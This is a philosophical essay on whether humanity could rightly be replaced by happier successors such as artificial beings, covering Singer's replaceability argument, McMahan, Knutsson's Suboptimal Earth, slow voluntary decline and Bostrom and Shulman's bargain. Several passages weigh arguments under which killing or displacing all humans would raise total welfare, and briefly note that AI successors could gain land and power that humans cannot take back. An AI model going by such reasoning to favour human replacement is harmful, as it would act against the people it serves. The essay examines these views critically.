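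Neutrality about creating successors doesn't extend to how we treat them afterwards. Bader's *The asymmetry* holds that a being's welfare gives us reasons if its existence is given, meaning that it exists in every outcome we can still choose between. Peter Singer's prior-existence view similarly counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do. A super-beneficiary's possible happiness is therefore no reason to build it, but once it exists, its happiness matters as much as anyone's.

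With Hong's figures, resources that give a human 1 unit of welfare would give super-beneficiaries 1,000. If both groups already exist, moving resources between them doesn't change the number of lives, so Bader's formula applies and favours the super-beneficiaries. Creating more humans would change the number of lives, so the formula gives no reason to do it. People could therefore create successors and then give them the resources humans need, and humanity could disappear without either step counting as a change for the worse. To avoid this danger, Hong looks for a principle that would stop existing super-beneficiaries from claiming all our resources.

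People who foresee the second stage have a person-affecting reason to oppose the first, because they would end up worse off, and if they refuse to create the successors, no successor exists to be wronged. Once the successors exist, these people can still object to losing their resources, but they must then compete with successors who would gain more from those resources. Limits on how much one person must give up for others' larger gains could still protect the existing people, but those limits come from a theory of fairness, not from neutrality about new lives.

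## Killing and replacing: are individuals interchangeable?

Someone who dies early loses a life and plans that a person who never exists doesn't have. On the total view, this difference may matter less than we expect, because a painless death removes the welfare the victim would have had, and a new life can add the same amount back.

This reasoning is familiar from debates about eating meat. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, traces it to the essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a pig that would have had 10 more units of welfare, to make room for another that will have 10 units in its whole life. The total is the same as if the first pig had lived on, and it is higher if the new pig will have 11 units. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. It works only if the new pig couldn't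 have existed without the killing, because otherwise keeping both pigs would give a higher total.

The encyclopedia entry *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* describes two ways to understand the offset. The animal may benefit because a short, happy life is better for it than no life at all, or the new animal's life may benefit the world enough to make up for the harm to the old one. The benefit to the animal is a poor defence of killing it. As one commentator on Singer's chapter points out, people born into slavery owed their existence to their parents' enslavement, but this didn't make it right to keep them as slaves. The benefit to the world is more relevant to replacing humanity, because the beings who gained would not be the ones who died.

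Singer thinks the argument has awkward consequences for meat eaters. It can't justify factory farming, where animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. Like O'Brien's argument about mice, it also seems to favour replacing most humans with small, happy animals. And it must apply to humans whose mental abilities are similar to those of replaceable animals. Singer imagines parents who have their child cloned and the clone modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clone lives happily until someone painlessly kills it for its organs, and the money from the organs pays for another clone. Anyone who accepts that pigs are replaceable would find it hard to object to this practice.

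### Total and prior-existence utilitarianism

Singer explains that utilitarians can avoid replaceability by changing whose welfare counts. The total version includes the 10 units that the new pig would gain. The prior-existence version excludes them because the new pig won't exist unless we create it. It includes only the 10 units that the first pig loses, so the killing is a loss.

A prior-existence utilitarian therefore has no reason to kill humans to make room for new successors, but successors who already exist could still have a claim on humans' resources.

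Singer thinks the prior-existence version is inadequate, and he uses a case of Parfit's to show why. A woman who is three months pregnant learns that her child will have a serious disability unless she takes a harmless pill. A second woman, not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives now will have the same disability, but that a child conceived in three months will not. Many people think it would be equally wrong for the first woman not to take the pill and for the second not to wait. Yet, as in other non-identity cases, the second woman would not harm her child by failing to wait. To explain why she would be acting wrongly, we seem to have to count the better life of a child who would never exist. Singer sees this as a step towards replaceability.

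McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that killing and replacing someone is different from the case of the woman who could wait. She will have one child either way, so hers is a Same Number Choice, but killing someone and creating a replacement changes how many people ever live. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Each option adds sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that our reasons for each are equally strong. One can therefore agree with Parfit about the two women and still deny that a new life makes up for a death.

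### Singer's attempts to exempt persons

Singer has never been comfortable saying that people like us are replaceable, but he has changed his mind about why we are not. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), he tentatively suggested applying the total version of utilitarianism to animals that aren't self-conscious and the prior-existence version to beings that are. He had dropped this idea by the second edition, according to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (online 2009).

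In the third edition, from 2011, Singer appeals to preferences. A self-aware being can want to go on living, and killing it frustrates this desire. A conscious animal with no idea of its own future can't have such a desire. Singer thinks that if someone killed a group of these animals in their sleep and created others like them, this would be no different, from the perspective of the animals' awareness, from falling asleep and waking up.

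The philosopher Lori Gruen objects that the line is less clear than this. A cow walking towards greener grass wants to get there, and killing her on the way frustrates that desire even if she has no concept of death. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that animals' ability to anticipate the future is a matter of degree and that our judgments about killing should reflect this.

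The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more serious challenge in a review of the first edition. He pointed out that preference utilitarianism still requires us to maximise something. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to take its place do the same?

Singer replies that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating a preference and then satisfying it need not be. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because we have plenty of water. He compares creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it to cancelling that debit. On this "debit view", the satisfied desires of a replacement can't make up for the frustrated desires of someone who dies.

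But nobody satisfies every preference, so even the best life would leave a small debit, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this result, Singer adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He thinks a universe full of love, knowledge and joy is better than one without sentient life, even if its inhabitants have some unsatisfied desires.

McMahan argues that this addition makes persons replaceable again. Suppose a new life would contain 100 units of preference-independent value and leave a debit of 30. Creating it is permissible because 100 outweighs 30. Suppose also that killing someone frustrates desires worth 200 units and prevents another 50 units of preference-independent value. Four new lives, each with a net value of 70, would add 280 and outweigh the loss of 250. Singer could rule this out by saying that no amount of preference-independent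 value can outweigh a frustrated preference. But then the 100 units in a new life couldn't outweigh its debit of 30, and it would be wrong to have children at all.

This objection seems decisive against Singer's combination of views. He has since given up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. McMahan calls the discussion of replaceability in Singer's 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek brief and inconclusive. McMahan also doubts that the change of theory makes much difference, because both theories make persons replaceable if they count the welfare of beings we could create, but not if they count only the welfare of those who will exist anyway.

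### People as receptacles

Singer describes the total view by comparing sentient beings to receptacles. It doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as its contents go into another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist outside a conscious being. But the image captures a common complaint about utilitarianism. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights on the ground that individuals have inherent value, objected that utilitarians treat individuals as receptacles of value. John Rawls similarly wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Hart's challenge suggests that utilitarians still treat individuals as receptacles if they count preferences instead of pleasure.

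The online article *separateness of persons* says that, on the standard interpretation, Rawls's complaint is about compensation. Avoiding toothache later compensates you for pain at the dentist's, but if you die, somebody else's greater happiness doesn't compensate you.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Receptacles* (2015) defends utilitarians by separating several complaints against them. One is that they care about happiness and forget the people who have it. Chappell agrees that this would be perverse, but replies that a utilitarian can say happiness matters *because* it is good for the person who feels it.

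A harder complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. The total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as she might between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake, because she values each person's welfare only as part of a total. He thinks she should care about each person for their own sake, and so feel torn between two people who matter equally.

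A utilitarian can value people in this way by treating each person's welfare as a separate good. Chappell calls this "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism, and contrasts it with a "token-monistic" version on which total welfare is the only thing good in itself. On the pluralistic version, a large benefit to one person can outweigh a smaller harm to another, but we would still have reason to regret the harm.

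Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the monistic version is a straw man. Total welfare is made up of individuals' welfare, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must value its parts too. Chappell replies that we can value a whole without caring which parts make it up. For example, he would enjoy a foot massage equally on his left foot or his right, and would have nothing to regret whichever he chose.

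Chappell's account explains how a utilitarian can respect people while making trade-offs between them, but it doesn't change which trade-offs are right. Connie may save either person whether she is torn or indifferent, and a ruler who kills humanity for the sake of happier successors may sincerely regret every death. In *equal vs identical value*, Chappell (2009) had already accepted a commenter's point that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles.

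### How much a death can count

Chappell replies to replacement itself by arguing that death interrupts people's plans and projects as well as preventing future happiness, and that utilitarians can count this interruption as bad in itself. If it is bad enough, it could easily outweigh the slight gain from replacing someone with a happier person.

The successors in Hong's argument would be much happier than the people they replace, and there is a limit to how bad thwarted plans can be. Suppose a woman has had 50 units of welfare when she dies painlessly in middle age, and would have had 40 more. If her thwarted plans counted for more than 50 units, her happy life would have been worse than no life at all, simply because it ended early. Few people would accept this. Her death is therefore a loss of at most 90 units, 40 in future welfare and 50 in thwarted plans.

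At that rate, eight billion deaths would subtract 720 billion units from the total. Replacing a billion later humans at 100 units each with ten billion super-beneficiaries at 10,000 each would add 99.9 trillion, nearly 140 times as much. Counting thwarted plans as a loss would therefore rule out replacement for a small gain but not for one of this size.

McMahan protects existing people in a different way. He thinks the strength of a person's interest in staying alive depends on how good their future would be and how closely their present mind is connected to their future one. These connections are normally strong in adults and weak in newborn babies and many animals. McMahan also holds that we have more reason to satisfy an existing interest than to produce the same benefit by creating someone. Together, these views make it much harder to justify killing an adult to replace them with someone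 happier, but he concedes that enough replacements would still outweigh the death.

McMahan therefore rejects every form of utilitarianism and adds a side-constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that replacing a person would never be permissible in practice. That is plausible when the replacement is one happier person, or even several. It is less certain when the replacement is trillions of excellent lives, because a constraint that can be overridden is most likely to give way when the stakes are enormous. Ruling out violent replacement whatever the numbers would require a stronger constraint than McMahan's.

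### Suboptimal Earth

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) applies the replaceability argument to everyone at once. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines. This would increase total welfare, perhaps only slightly. On traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, the killing would be right if no available act had better results.

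Knutsson uses the case to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, philosophers have objected that this theory would require us to destroy the world if we could, because a world without sentient life contains no suffering. Knutsson replies that Suboptimal Earth is an equally good objection to traditional utilitarianism, which many of them preferred.

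Made-up figures show how the theories differ:

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Everyone dies and nobody follows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and successors follow | 200 | 30 | 170 |

A traditional utilitarian ranks the successors' future first. A negative utilitarian ranks the empty future first and the successors' future last, because it contains the most suffering. Both theories favour killing everyone, the first to replace them with the successors and the second to prevent suffering.

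Knutsson claims that arguments of this kind are "at least as persuasive" against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism. He doesn't claim that they refute either theory. Someone could accept his comparison and reject both theories, or decide that neither argument has much force.

He goes further and suggests that the traditional utilitarian's killing is the more objectionable of the two. We often accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down an injured animal, but creating extra happiness doesn't seem to justify it. These examples are less helpful than they look, because the attacker is a threat and the animal benefits, whereas most victims of world destruction would be innocent people who wanted to live.

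Knutsson's comparison is also less convincing to anyone who thinks happiness has value. In another of his cases, the world is a paradise except for some brief, mild suffering, and negative utilitarianism still favours killing everyone. The traditional utilitarian would at least replace the paradise with something good. Knutsson believes that nothing is positively good for anyone, so what we call happiness is only the absence of problems. If he is right, the successors' happiness is no gain, but most of his opponents would reject that premise. His case for parity is strongest if we set aside the value of the two futures and consider only the violence.

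### "It would never happen" and "we would never do it"

Utilitarians often reply to gruesome examples by saying that killing would not have the best results in real life. Knutsson answers that negative utilitarians can say the same. Both have practical reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values. If only humans died, more wild animals might suffer in their place, and if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again.

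Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone without replacing them would be easier than killing and replacing them. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and killing everyone with engineered diseases would be extremely difficult. Advanced artificial intelligence is a more plausible cause of extinction, but it might spread into space and create vast numbers of sentient beings. For a negative utilitarian that could be a catastrophe, while for a traditional utilitarian it could be the replacement in Suboptimal Earth. Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to such technology is plausibly best on the traditional view, because a failed attempt could lose an enormous amount of welfare. Still, someone might one day be confident enough of success that killing would have the highest expected value.

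A related reply is that utilitarians should not calculate whether to kill people, because they will usually do more good by developing a firm disposition against it. Knutsson points out that this doesn't change the theory's standard of right action, so killing everyone could still be right even if a good utilitarian would refuse to do it. The same disposition also might not be best for everyone. A dictator with the power to replace humanity might produce more welfare by being willing to use it. And if utilitarians should ever calculate, it seems they should do so when a decision affects the whole future.

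Killing may also not be the best option in Suboptimal Earth. If there is room for both groups, a utilitarian should prefer to keep the humans and add the successors. This is a good reply when resources are plentiful, but it makes humanity's survival depend on there being no better use for the resources humans consume.

Some utilitarians would accept the conclusion. If only experiences matter, and not whose they are, then replacing us with happier beings is an improvement, and our horror at the idea may be a product of evolution. A more radical version holds that nobody persists over time, so your future self is already a new person. Killing and replacing you would then only swap one possible new person for another. But on that view, shooting someone is much like preventing a conception, which seems a good reason to reject it.

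Others who give great weight to consequences would refuse to replace humanity because they also care about fair terms of cooperation or are unsure that utilitarianism is true. They can reasonably reject Suboptimal Earth on these grounds, but they are no longer defending utilitarianism as a complete account of right and wrong.

### When nobody dies early

Suppose every human is a convinced utilitarian and chooses to die so that happier beings can exist. Many people would find this less disturbing than Suboptimal Earth because nobody forces anyone to die. But these people's lives still end early, and they still abandon their projects. In gradual replacement nobody dies early, so McMahan's constraint against killing does not apply.

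McMahan's priority for existing interests doesn't favour future human children over the successors either, because neither group exists yet. He believes we have a reason to create a better-off individual rather than a different, less well-off one. The principles he uses to protect living people therefore favour the happier successors in a choice between possible beings, as far as welfare is concerned.

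The complaint about interchangeability is also weaker when applied to merely possible people. Connie's mistake was to feel indifferent between two people who already existed. Chappell admits that we can't want a merely possible child to exist for that child's own sake, because the child may never exist. He thinks we can still value different possible lives separately, and regret that one of them will never happen. He argues that if possible people are interchangeable after all, every moral theory has to accept it.

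Living people could still complain about thwarted plans, because an end to human births would frustrate their hopes of having children and grandchildren.

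## What a slow transition changes

The two peaceful routes that Shiller describes would have different effects on people's hopes of having children. If a generation of artificial beings follows the last human generation, nobody alive now has any more human children. If the human population shrinks gradually instead, most people can still have a child, because a population halves each generation when couples average one child.

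On either route, the objections to killing no longer apply. The objection to coercion doesn't apply either, provided people really choose to have fewer children. But the successors might still have less welfare than we expect, or none. Someone who thinks a world without humans is worse will think so however humanity ends. People who live near the end may also lose something, even if they live long lives.

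The condition about choice is hard to meet, since Shiller wouldn't bar anyone from having human children. Suppose 99 per cent of eight billion people had families small enough to halve their numbers each generation, while the other 1 per cent and their descendants kept their numbers steady. After ten generations, the first group would have shrunk from 7.92 billion to about 8 million, but the second would still number 80 million. Some humans would therefore probably remain after a voluntary decline. Ending humanity would take either unanimity or pressure on the people who held out.

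In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who judges acts by whether they follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If a slow transition involves no violence, the contractualist's case against it depends mainly on what it would be like to live through.

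### Going extinct and being extinct

A slower transition changes the process of going extinct, which can involve killing, fear and loneliness. It still leads to the same state, the absence of humans.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. He objected to the loss of all later happiness, and that objection doesn't apply to replacement by happy successors. Someone who thinks only the process is bad could also accept replacement if it were gentle enough.

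Other losses belong to the state but aren't losses of welfare. *Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. Successors might finish some of it, such as a complete theory of physics, but not a project that matters to people because humans are doing it. A slow transition does help here, since a population that halves each generation has about a thousand years to finish its projects.

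### What the delay costs

On the total view, a slow transition delays the gains from replacement. Suppose the first human generation numbers eight billion and each later generation is half the size of the one before. The resources this frees go to successors, who get *k* times as much welfare from them as humans would. We measure welfare in human-life equivalents, each equal to the welfare in one ordinary human life.

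The human generations number 8 billion, 4 billion, 2 billion and so on, which adds up to 16 billion lives. If successors had used all the resources from the start, they would have produced 16*k* billion life equivalents instead. The delay therefore causes a one-time loss of 16(*k* − 1) billion life equivalents.

The table compares several transitions over 1,000 generations, with *k* at 10.

| Transition | Human lives (billions) | Total welfare (billions of life equivalents) | Shortfall |
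|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successors use everything from the start | 0 | 80,000 | – |
| One last human generation | 8 | 79,928 | 0.09% |
| Each human generation half the last | 16 | 79,856 | 0.18% |
| Each human generation nine-tenths of the last | 80 | 79,280 | 0.9% |
| No replacement | 8,000 | 8,000 | 90% |

As *k* grows, the shortfall from halving approaches 0.2 per cent. The true shortfall is smaller still, because people alive today have already lived part of their lives. Instant replacement would also mean killing everyone alive today, as in Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth.

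A delay that lowers total welfare by 0.2 per cent still matters to a total utilitarian, because the total is so large. If *k* is 1,000, the loss is about 16 trillion life equivalents, or 2,000 times the welfare of everyone in the first generation. But an extra 0.2 per cent risk that the project fails and leaves nothing of value would cancel the benefit of hurrying, and any greater risk would outweigh it. The total view therefore gives little reason to hurry unless a fast transition is almost exactly as safe as a slow one.

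Discounting the future changes this. To discount is to give welfare less weight the later it comes, perhaps because a disaster might first destroy humans and successors alike. If *d* is the weight of each generation relative to the one before, and the future has no fixed end, the delay costs this share of the discounted total:

(*k* − 1)/*k* × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *d*/2)

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a generation thirty years from now has about 74 per cent of the weight of the present one. When *k* is large, the delay then reduces the total by 41 per cent. The reduction is about 6 per cent at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent and about 74 per cent at 3 per cent. The transition looked trivial only because a long future followed it, and discounting removes most of that future's weight. Someone who discounted at 1 per cent could accept a large extra risk of failure in order to avoid the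 delay.

### Living near the end

These sums assume that the last humans live as well as anyone else. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that exactly when humanity disappears doesn't matter from an impersonal perspective, but can reasonably matter to the people involved. They want successors who will think about them and their work, much as many people want children. According to Handfield's *A good exit*, Lenman compares the prospect of imminent extinction to planning a family and then discovering that you can't have one.

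In his lecture *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler explores this loss through P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan, but nobody will come after them. James imagines widespread apathy, in which even sex, food and music lose much of their appeal. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible, though not necessarily every detail. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after our own deaths.

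Most of James's characters grew up thinking that humanity would continue, so they may be suffering from disappointed expectations. Scheffler doubts, however, that people who had always known they were the last generation would accept it as we accept our own mortality. He thinks it at least as likely that they would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) doubts that life without future generations would be so bleak, because people achieve most of their goals, such as graduating, marrying, travelling and writing books, within their own lifetimes. A nurse or a postal worker may have few ambitions that reach beyond the lives of the people they love. Trisel also thinks that friendship and the enjoyment of beauty can make life worthwhile without serving any goal. This is a good answer to the claim that life would be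 pointless, but it is less effective against Scheffler's suggestion that people would stop enjoying such things. However, Scheffler is aware that his evidence for this suggestion comes from a novel.

He also draws a bolder conclusion, that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. He reasons that we would treat universal infertility as a catastrophe, though we don't treat the eventual death of everyone now alive as one. *Valuing the "afterlife"* calls this argument fallacious and objects to its reliance on James's story. One problem is that James's characters face both their own deaths and the absence of successors, so their despair may show that the two together are far worse than death alone without showing which matters more. The case against replacement doesn't depend on the bolder claim, since even a modest loss of confidence would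 make the last generations' lives worse.

Shiller's point about artificial company for the last humans applies better to some of the activities that Scheffler thinks would suffer than to others. Successors could be an audience for artists and writers, and they could carry on traditions if they cared about them. But a scientist looking for a cure for cancer would have ever fewer patients to help, and someone devoted to the survival of a nation might not regard artificial beings as its members. Company would therefore ease part of the worry, and more of it if the successors shared our culture.

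Handfield's account of what later generations contribute supports this. He divides the welfare of a generation *i* into two parts:

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ stands for the private goods that generation *i* produces and enjoys itself, *s*ᵢ(*n*) for shared goods, which depend on later generations continuing its projects, and *n* for the total number of generations. Handfield says that shared goods require cultural continuity but not membership of the same biological species. If unrelated aliens happened to make the discoveries we had hoped our descendants would make, we would not benefit, but we might if successors who had learned from us made them.

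Even if the successors provide no shared goods, a slow decline might protect nearly everyone. Suppose that shared goods normally add 30 units to a life, and that people lose all 30 if no human generation follows theirs, 20 if only one does and 10 if only two do. If eight billion people form the last generation, they lose 240 billion units in total. If the population instead halves with each generation, the last three generations contain about 13 people in total, who lose roughly 205 units. Lenman and Handfield both stress that some generation has to come last, but a slow decline can make that generation small.

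This result depends on people needing only *some* human successors. Perhaps they also mind if the next generation is smaller, because there will be fewer people to read their books, speak their language or keep up their town. If a generation half the size provides only half the shared goods, each of the 16 billion people in the decline loses 15 units, and the total loss is again 240 billion. If shared goods are proportional to the next generation's size relative to the current one, the total is 240 billion at any rate of decline, because a slower transition makes each person's loss smaller but imposes a loss on more people. Whether a slower transition reduces the total loss therefore depends partly on what people want from posterity, and nobody knows how most people would react.

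On the total view, 240 billion units is small compared with the gains from replacement. It could matter much more for Shiller, because his Future Beneficence Principle applies only when existing people lose comparatively little.

### Averages at a time and across all time

The average view defined so far is timeless, since it averages over everyone who ever lives. A momentary version averages over only those alive at a given time and judges a history by how high that average is at each moment. Both versions can favour a world of happier successors yet rank the ways of getting there differently.

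Suppose eight billion humans, each getting 1 unit of welfare a year, live alongside 80 billion successors who each get 100. The momentary average is 91. Painlessly killing all the humans would immediately raise it to 100, but would lower the timeless average, because the dead would still count and their lives would contain less welfare. Getting rid of people who are less happy than the rest is therefore an improvement by the momentary average, while the timeless average gives a reason to let them live out their lives.

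This reason is easily outweighed. If everyone normally lives for a hundred years and each human loses forty of them, about 360 million extra successors would restore the timeless average. The resources eight billion humans had been using could support far more successors than that.

The two averages also treat the end of a decline differently. If humanity had no successors, the last 13 people would determine the momentary average for three generations but would hardly affect the timeless one. Under the momentary average, three generations of loneliness among those 13 people would count as much as three generations of misery among billions. That seems a serious fault, even if one sympathises with the momentary average's focus on how well things are going at the time.

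The choice of welfare measure also affects whether it is better for humanity to last longer. Handfield compares two histories that contain equally good lives, matched one to one. In one, a population the size of New York City soon dies out, while in the other, a population the size of an English town lasts much longer. Both histories have the same total and timeless average welfare, but the longer one scores far higher if we add up the average welfare at each moment.

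Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history. He quotes Lenman's argument that a species has no natural life story, so dying young has "no obvious analogue" for a species. If that is right, spreading humanity's last 16 billion lives over a thousand years isn't better in itself than fitting them into a century. The case for a slow transition must then rest on its effects on the people living through it, or on how likely it is to succeed.

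### Small steps and a changing lineage

A slow transition can also make a large change hard to see because it happens in small steps, such as a couple having one child instead of two or an employer giving a job to a machine. If each step makes the world better, then by transitivity the whole series does too. But if each step is only permissible, we can't conclude that the whole series is. For example, it is permissible for one couple to remain childless, but it doesn't follow that it is permissible for everyone to.

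Respecting everyone's rights at each step doesn't help much either. In a discussion of the online essay *Alignment and succession*, one commenter points out that humans could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights. They might willingly sell their land and hand over their work until they had no influence left.

Some gradual changes nevertheless seem different in kind from replacement. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery opposes letting artificial beings replace humanity, even if they would be better than us, but makes an exception for very gradual improvement. Each generation must come from the one before and endorse the one after, with no moment of replacement. Her model is the evolution of humans from apes. She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the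 chimpanzees and take over the planet.

Both stories end with different beings in charge, and the total view gives no reason to prefer either ending if the final welfare is the same. Panickssery thinks the important difference is descent. She is unsure whether she would support editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

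Even if each generation endorses its own step, people at the start might not endorse the result. If every generation accepted children who differed from itself by five points on some scale of values, the twentieth generation after ours could differ from us by a hundred. We might be horrified by its members, even though no parents objected to their own children. The changes could also alter what people were willing to endorse. On the other hand, many of our ancestors would have been horrified by us, and few of us think this shows that they should have stopped having children. Endorsement at each step seems to make a change less of an imposition, but it is weak evidence that the change is good.

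It is also unclear what has to continue for a lineage to remain human. Finneron-Burns's 2024 paper *‘Humanity’* discusses a case of Johann Frick's in which human generations follow one another, but each starts with no inherited culture and no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Successors like those proposed by Lavazza and Vilaça would carry on human culture by inheriting human ways of thinking, though they would not be biological descendants. On Handfield's account of shared goods, they might be better heirs than Frick's isolated generations.

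A third possibility is that humans and machines become parts of the same thing. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes how something a lineage produces internally can become a heritable part of a larger entity, and suggests that the growing interdependence of humans and AI makes such transitions timely to study. If this happened, there might be no date at which successors replaced humanity. But the human part could either flourish or dwindle to almost nothing, so people who care about humanity would still have to ask how much of it was left.

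### Being able to stop

The most practical advantage of a slow transition is that people can change their minds. An instant replacement leaves no humans to reverse it, whereas today's population would still be about a billion after halving three times.

Suppose *k* is again 10, but there is one chance in ten that the successors have no welfare at all. If successors take over at once, the expected total over 1,000 generations is 90 per cent of 80,000 billion life equivalents, or 72,000 billion. In a slow transition, people might discover the mistake after the human population has halved three times. If the population then doubled each generation until it was back to eight billion, there would be only 27 billion fewer human lives than the 8,000 billion there would have been without a transition. The chance of such a recovery adds about 797 billion to the expected total, while the delay subtracts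 about 130 billion.

When *k* is above about 56, the delay loses more welfare than the recovery adds, because a surviving humanity produces so little welfare compared with successful successors. But if people could use the pause to create successors who did have welfare, rather than just return to their old way of life, the value of stopping would grow with *k*, and the slow route would do better however large *k* was.

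All this assumes that the mistake is discovered in time. Shiller thinks it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can ever tell whether artificial minds are conscious. If nobody can, going slowly won't help anyone discover the mistake. Panickssery draws a more cautious conclusion from the risk of error. She thinks biology and evolution already provide a reliable way to improve and reflect, and that looking for a faster one is too dangerous unless humanity is doomed anyway.

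The transition also becomes harder to stop as it proceeds. After twenty halvings about 7,600 people remain, and after thirty only seven, who might be too old or too closely related to rebuild the population. Even a large population would need enough land and political power to reverse course, and by then successors might control both. If the successors had welfare, but less than people had hoped, taking resources back could harm beings who already exist.

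People who wanted to keep the option permanently would have to stop the decline while humanity could still recover. The loss from a slow transition, which counts only once on the total view, would then recur in every later generation.

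## What keeping a small human population changes

Suppose the decline stops at a remnant that keeps a fixed share *s* of the world's resources for good. If successors get *k* times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do, the remnant lowers total welfare by this share:

*s* × (*k* − 1)/*k*

When *k* is large, this is almost exactly *s*. With 0.01 per cent of the resources that could sustain eight billion people, the remnant would number 800,000 and would lower the total by just under 0.01 per cent in every generation. The halving decline in the last section causes a larger loss at first, but it is a one-off loss. The remnant's accumulated loss takes 2/*s* generations to equal it, which here is 20,000 generations, or 600,000 years.

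If the future could hold the 10^52 simulated lives that Bostrom estimates, keeping the small human population would mean 10^48 fewer of them. On the total view, it is therefore best to keep no humans, as long as successors can always make better use of the resources. The answer would change if successors ran out of good uses for extra resources, if their own lives went better with humans around, or if humans could live on something that successors had no use for.

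### Averages in a world full of successors

On the total view, a human remnant living on spare resources would be a gain, because its members would have good lives. On the average view, the remnant can make the world worse even if its members have good lives and harm no one. For example, a trillion successors might have welfare 100 whether or not ten million humans live beside them at 50. Adding the humans would lower average welfare from 100 to 99.9995.

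This is an instance of the result from Tarsney and Thomas that likens the average view to a critical-level view. If the background population, meaning the beings who will exist whatever we choose, has *Z* members with average welfare *c*, adding *n* beings at welfare *w* changes the average by:

*n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*)

The numerator of this fraction is the value that a critical-level view with critical level *c* would give the newcomers. When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly depends on whom we add, so the two views rank the possible additions in the same order.

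Suppose we must choose between a remnant of ten million humans with welfare of 50 each and one of a million humans at 20. The first has the higher average on its own. But if the successors are at 100, the first remnant falls short of their average by 50 per person, or 500 million units in total, and the second by 80 per person, or 80 million in total. Once there are more than about 714,000 successors, the average view favours the smaller and much less happy remnant, and it ranks having no remnant higher still.

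Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for variable-value views. Under the variable-value formula used earlier, with *K* at ten billion, adding the ten million humans to the trillion successors raises the value by about 98,000 units because there are more lives, but lowers it by nearly five million because the average falls.

The successors might not be the only background population. In the published version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. If nine trillion animals at welfare zero lived alongside the trillion successors, the background average would be 10, and humans at 50 would raise it. On the average view, whether to keep a human remnant could therefore depend on how many animals there are, just as whether to have a child could depend on how well off the ancient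 Egyptians were.

### Bostrom and Shulman's bargain

A more promising case for keeping a small human population comes from bargaining between people with different values. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they think C may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A, because digital minds would make astronomical wealth possible. If available resources grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent would still be a hundred times what humans have now.

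Suppose nobody knows whether A or B will happen. A total utilitarian should reject C only if the chance of B is above about 99.99 per cent, and someone who cares only about humans should reject it only if the chance of A is above 90 per cent. Both chances can't be that high, so at least one side should accept C, and both should if neither chance is above its threshold.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that choosing C in advance hedges against moral error, reflects the variety of moral views people hold, and makes sense in game theory and practical politics. None of these reasons makes C better than B on the total view, but they give people who find that view attractive a reason not to rely on it alone.

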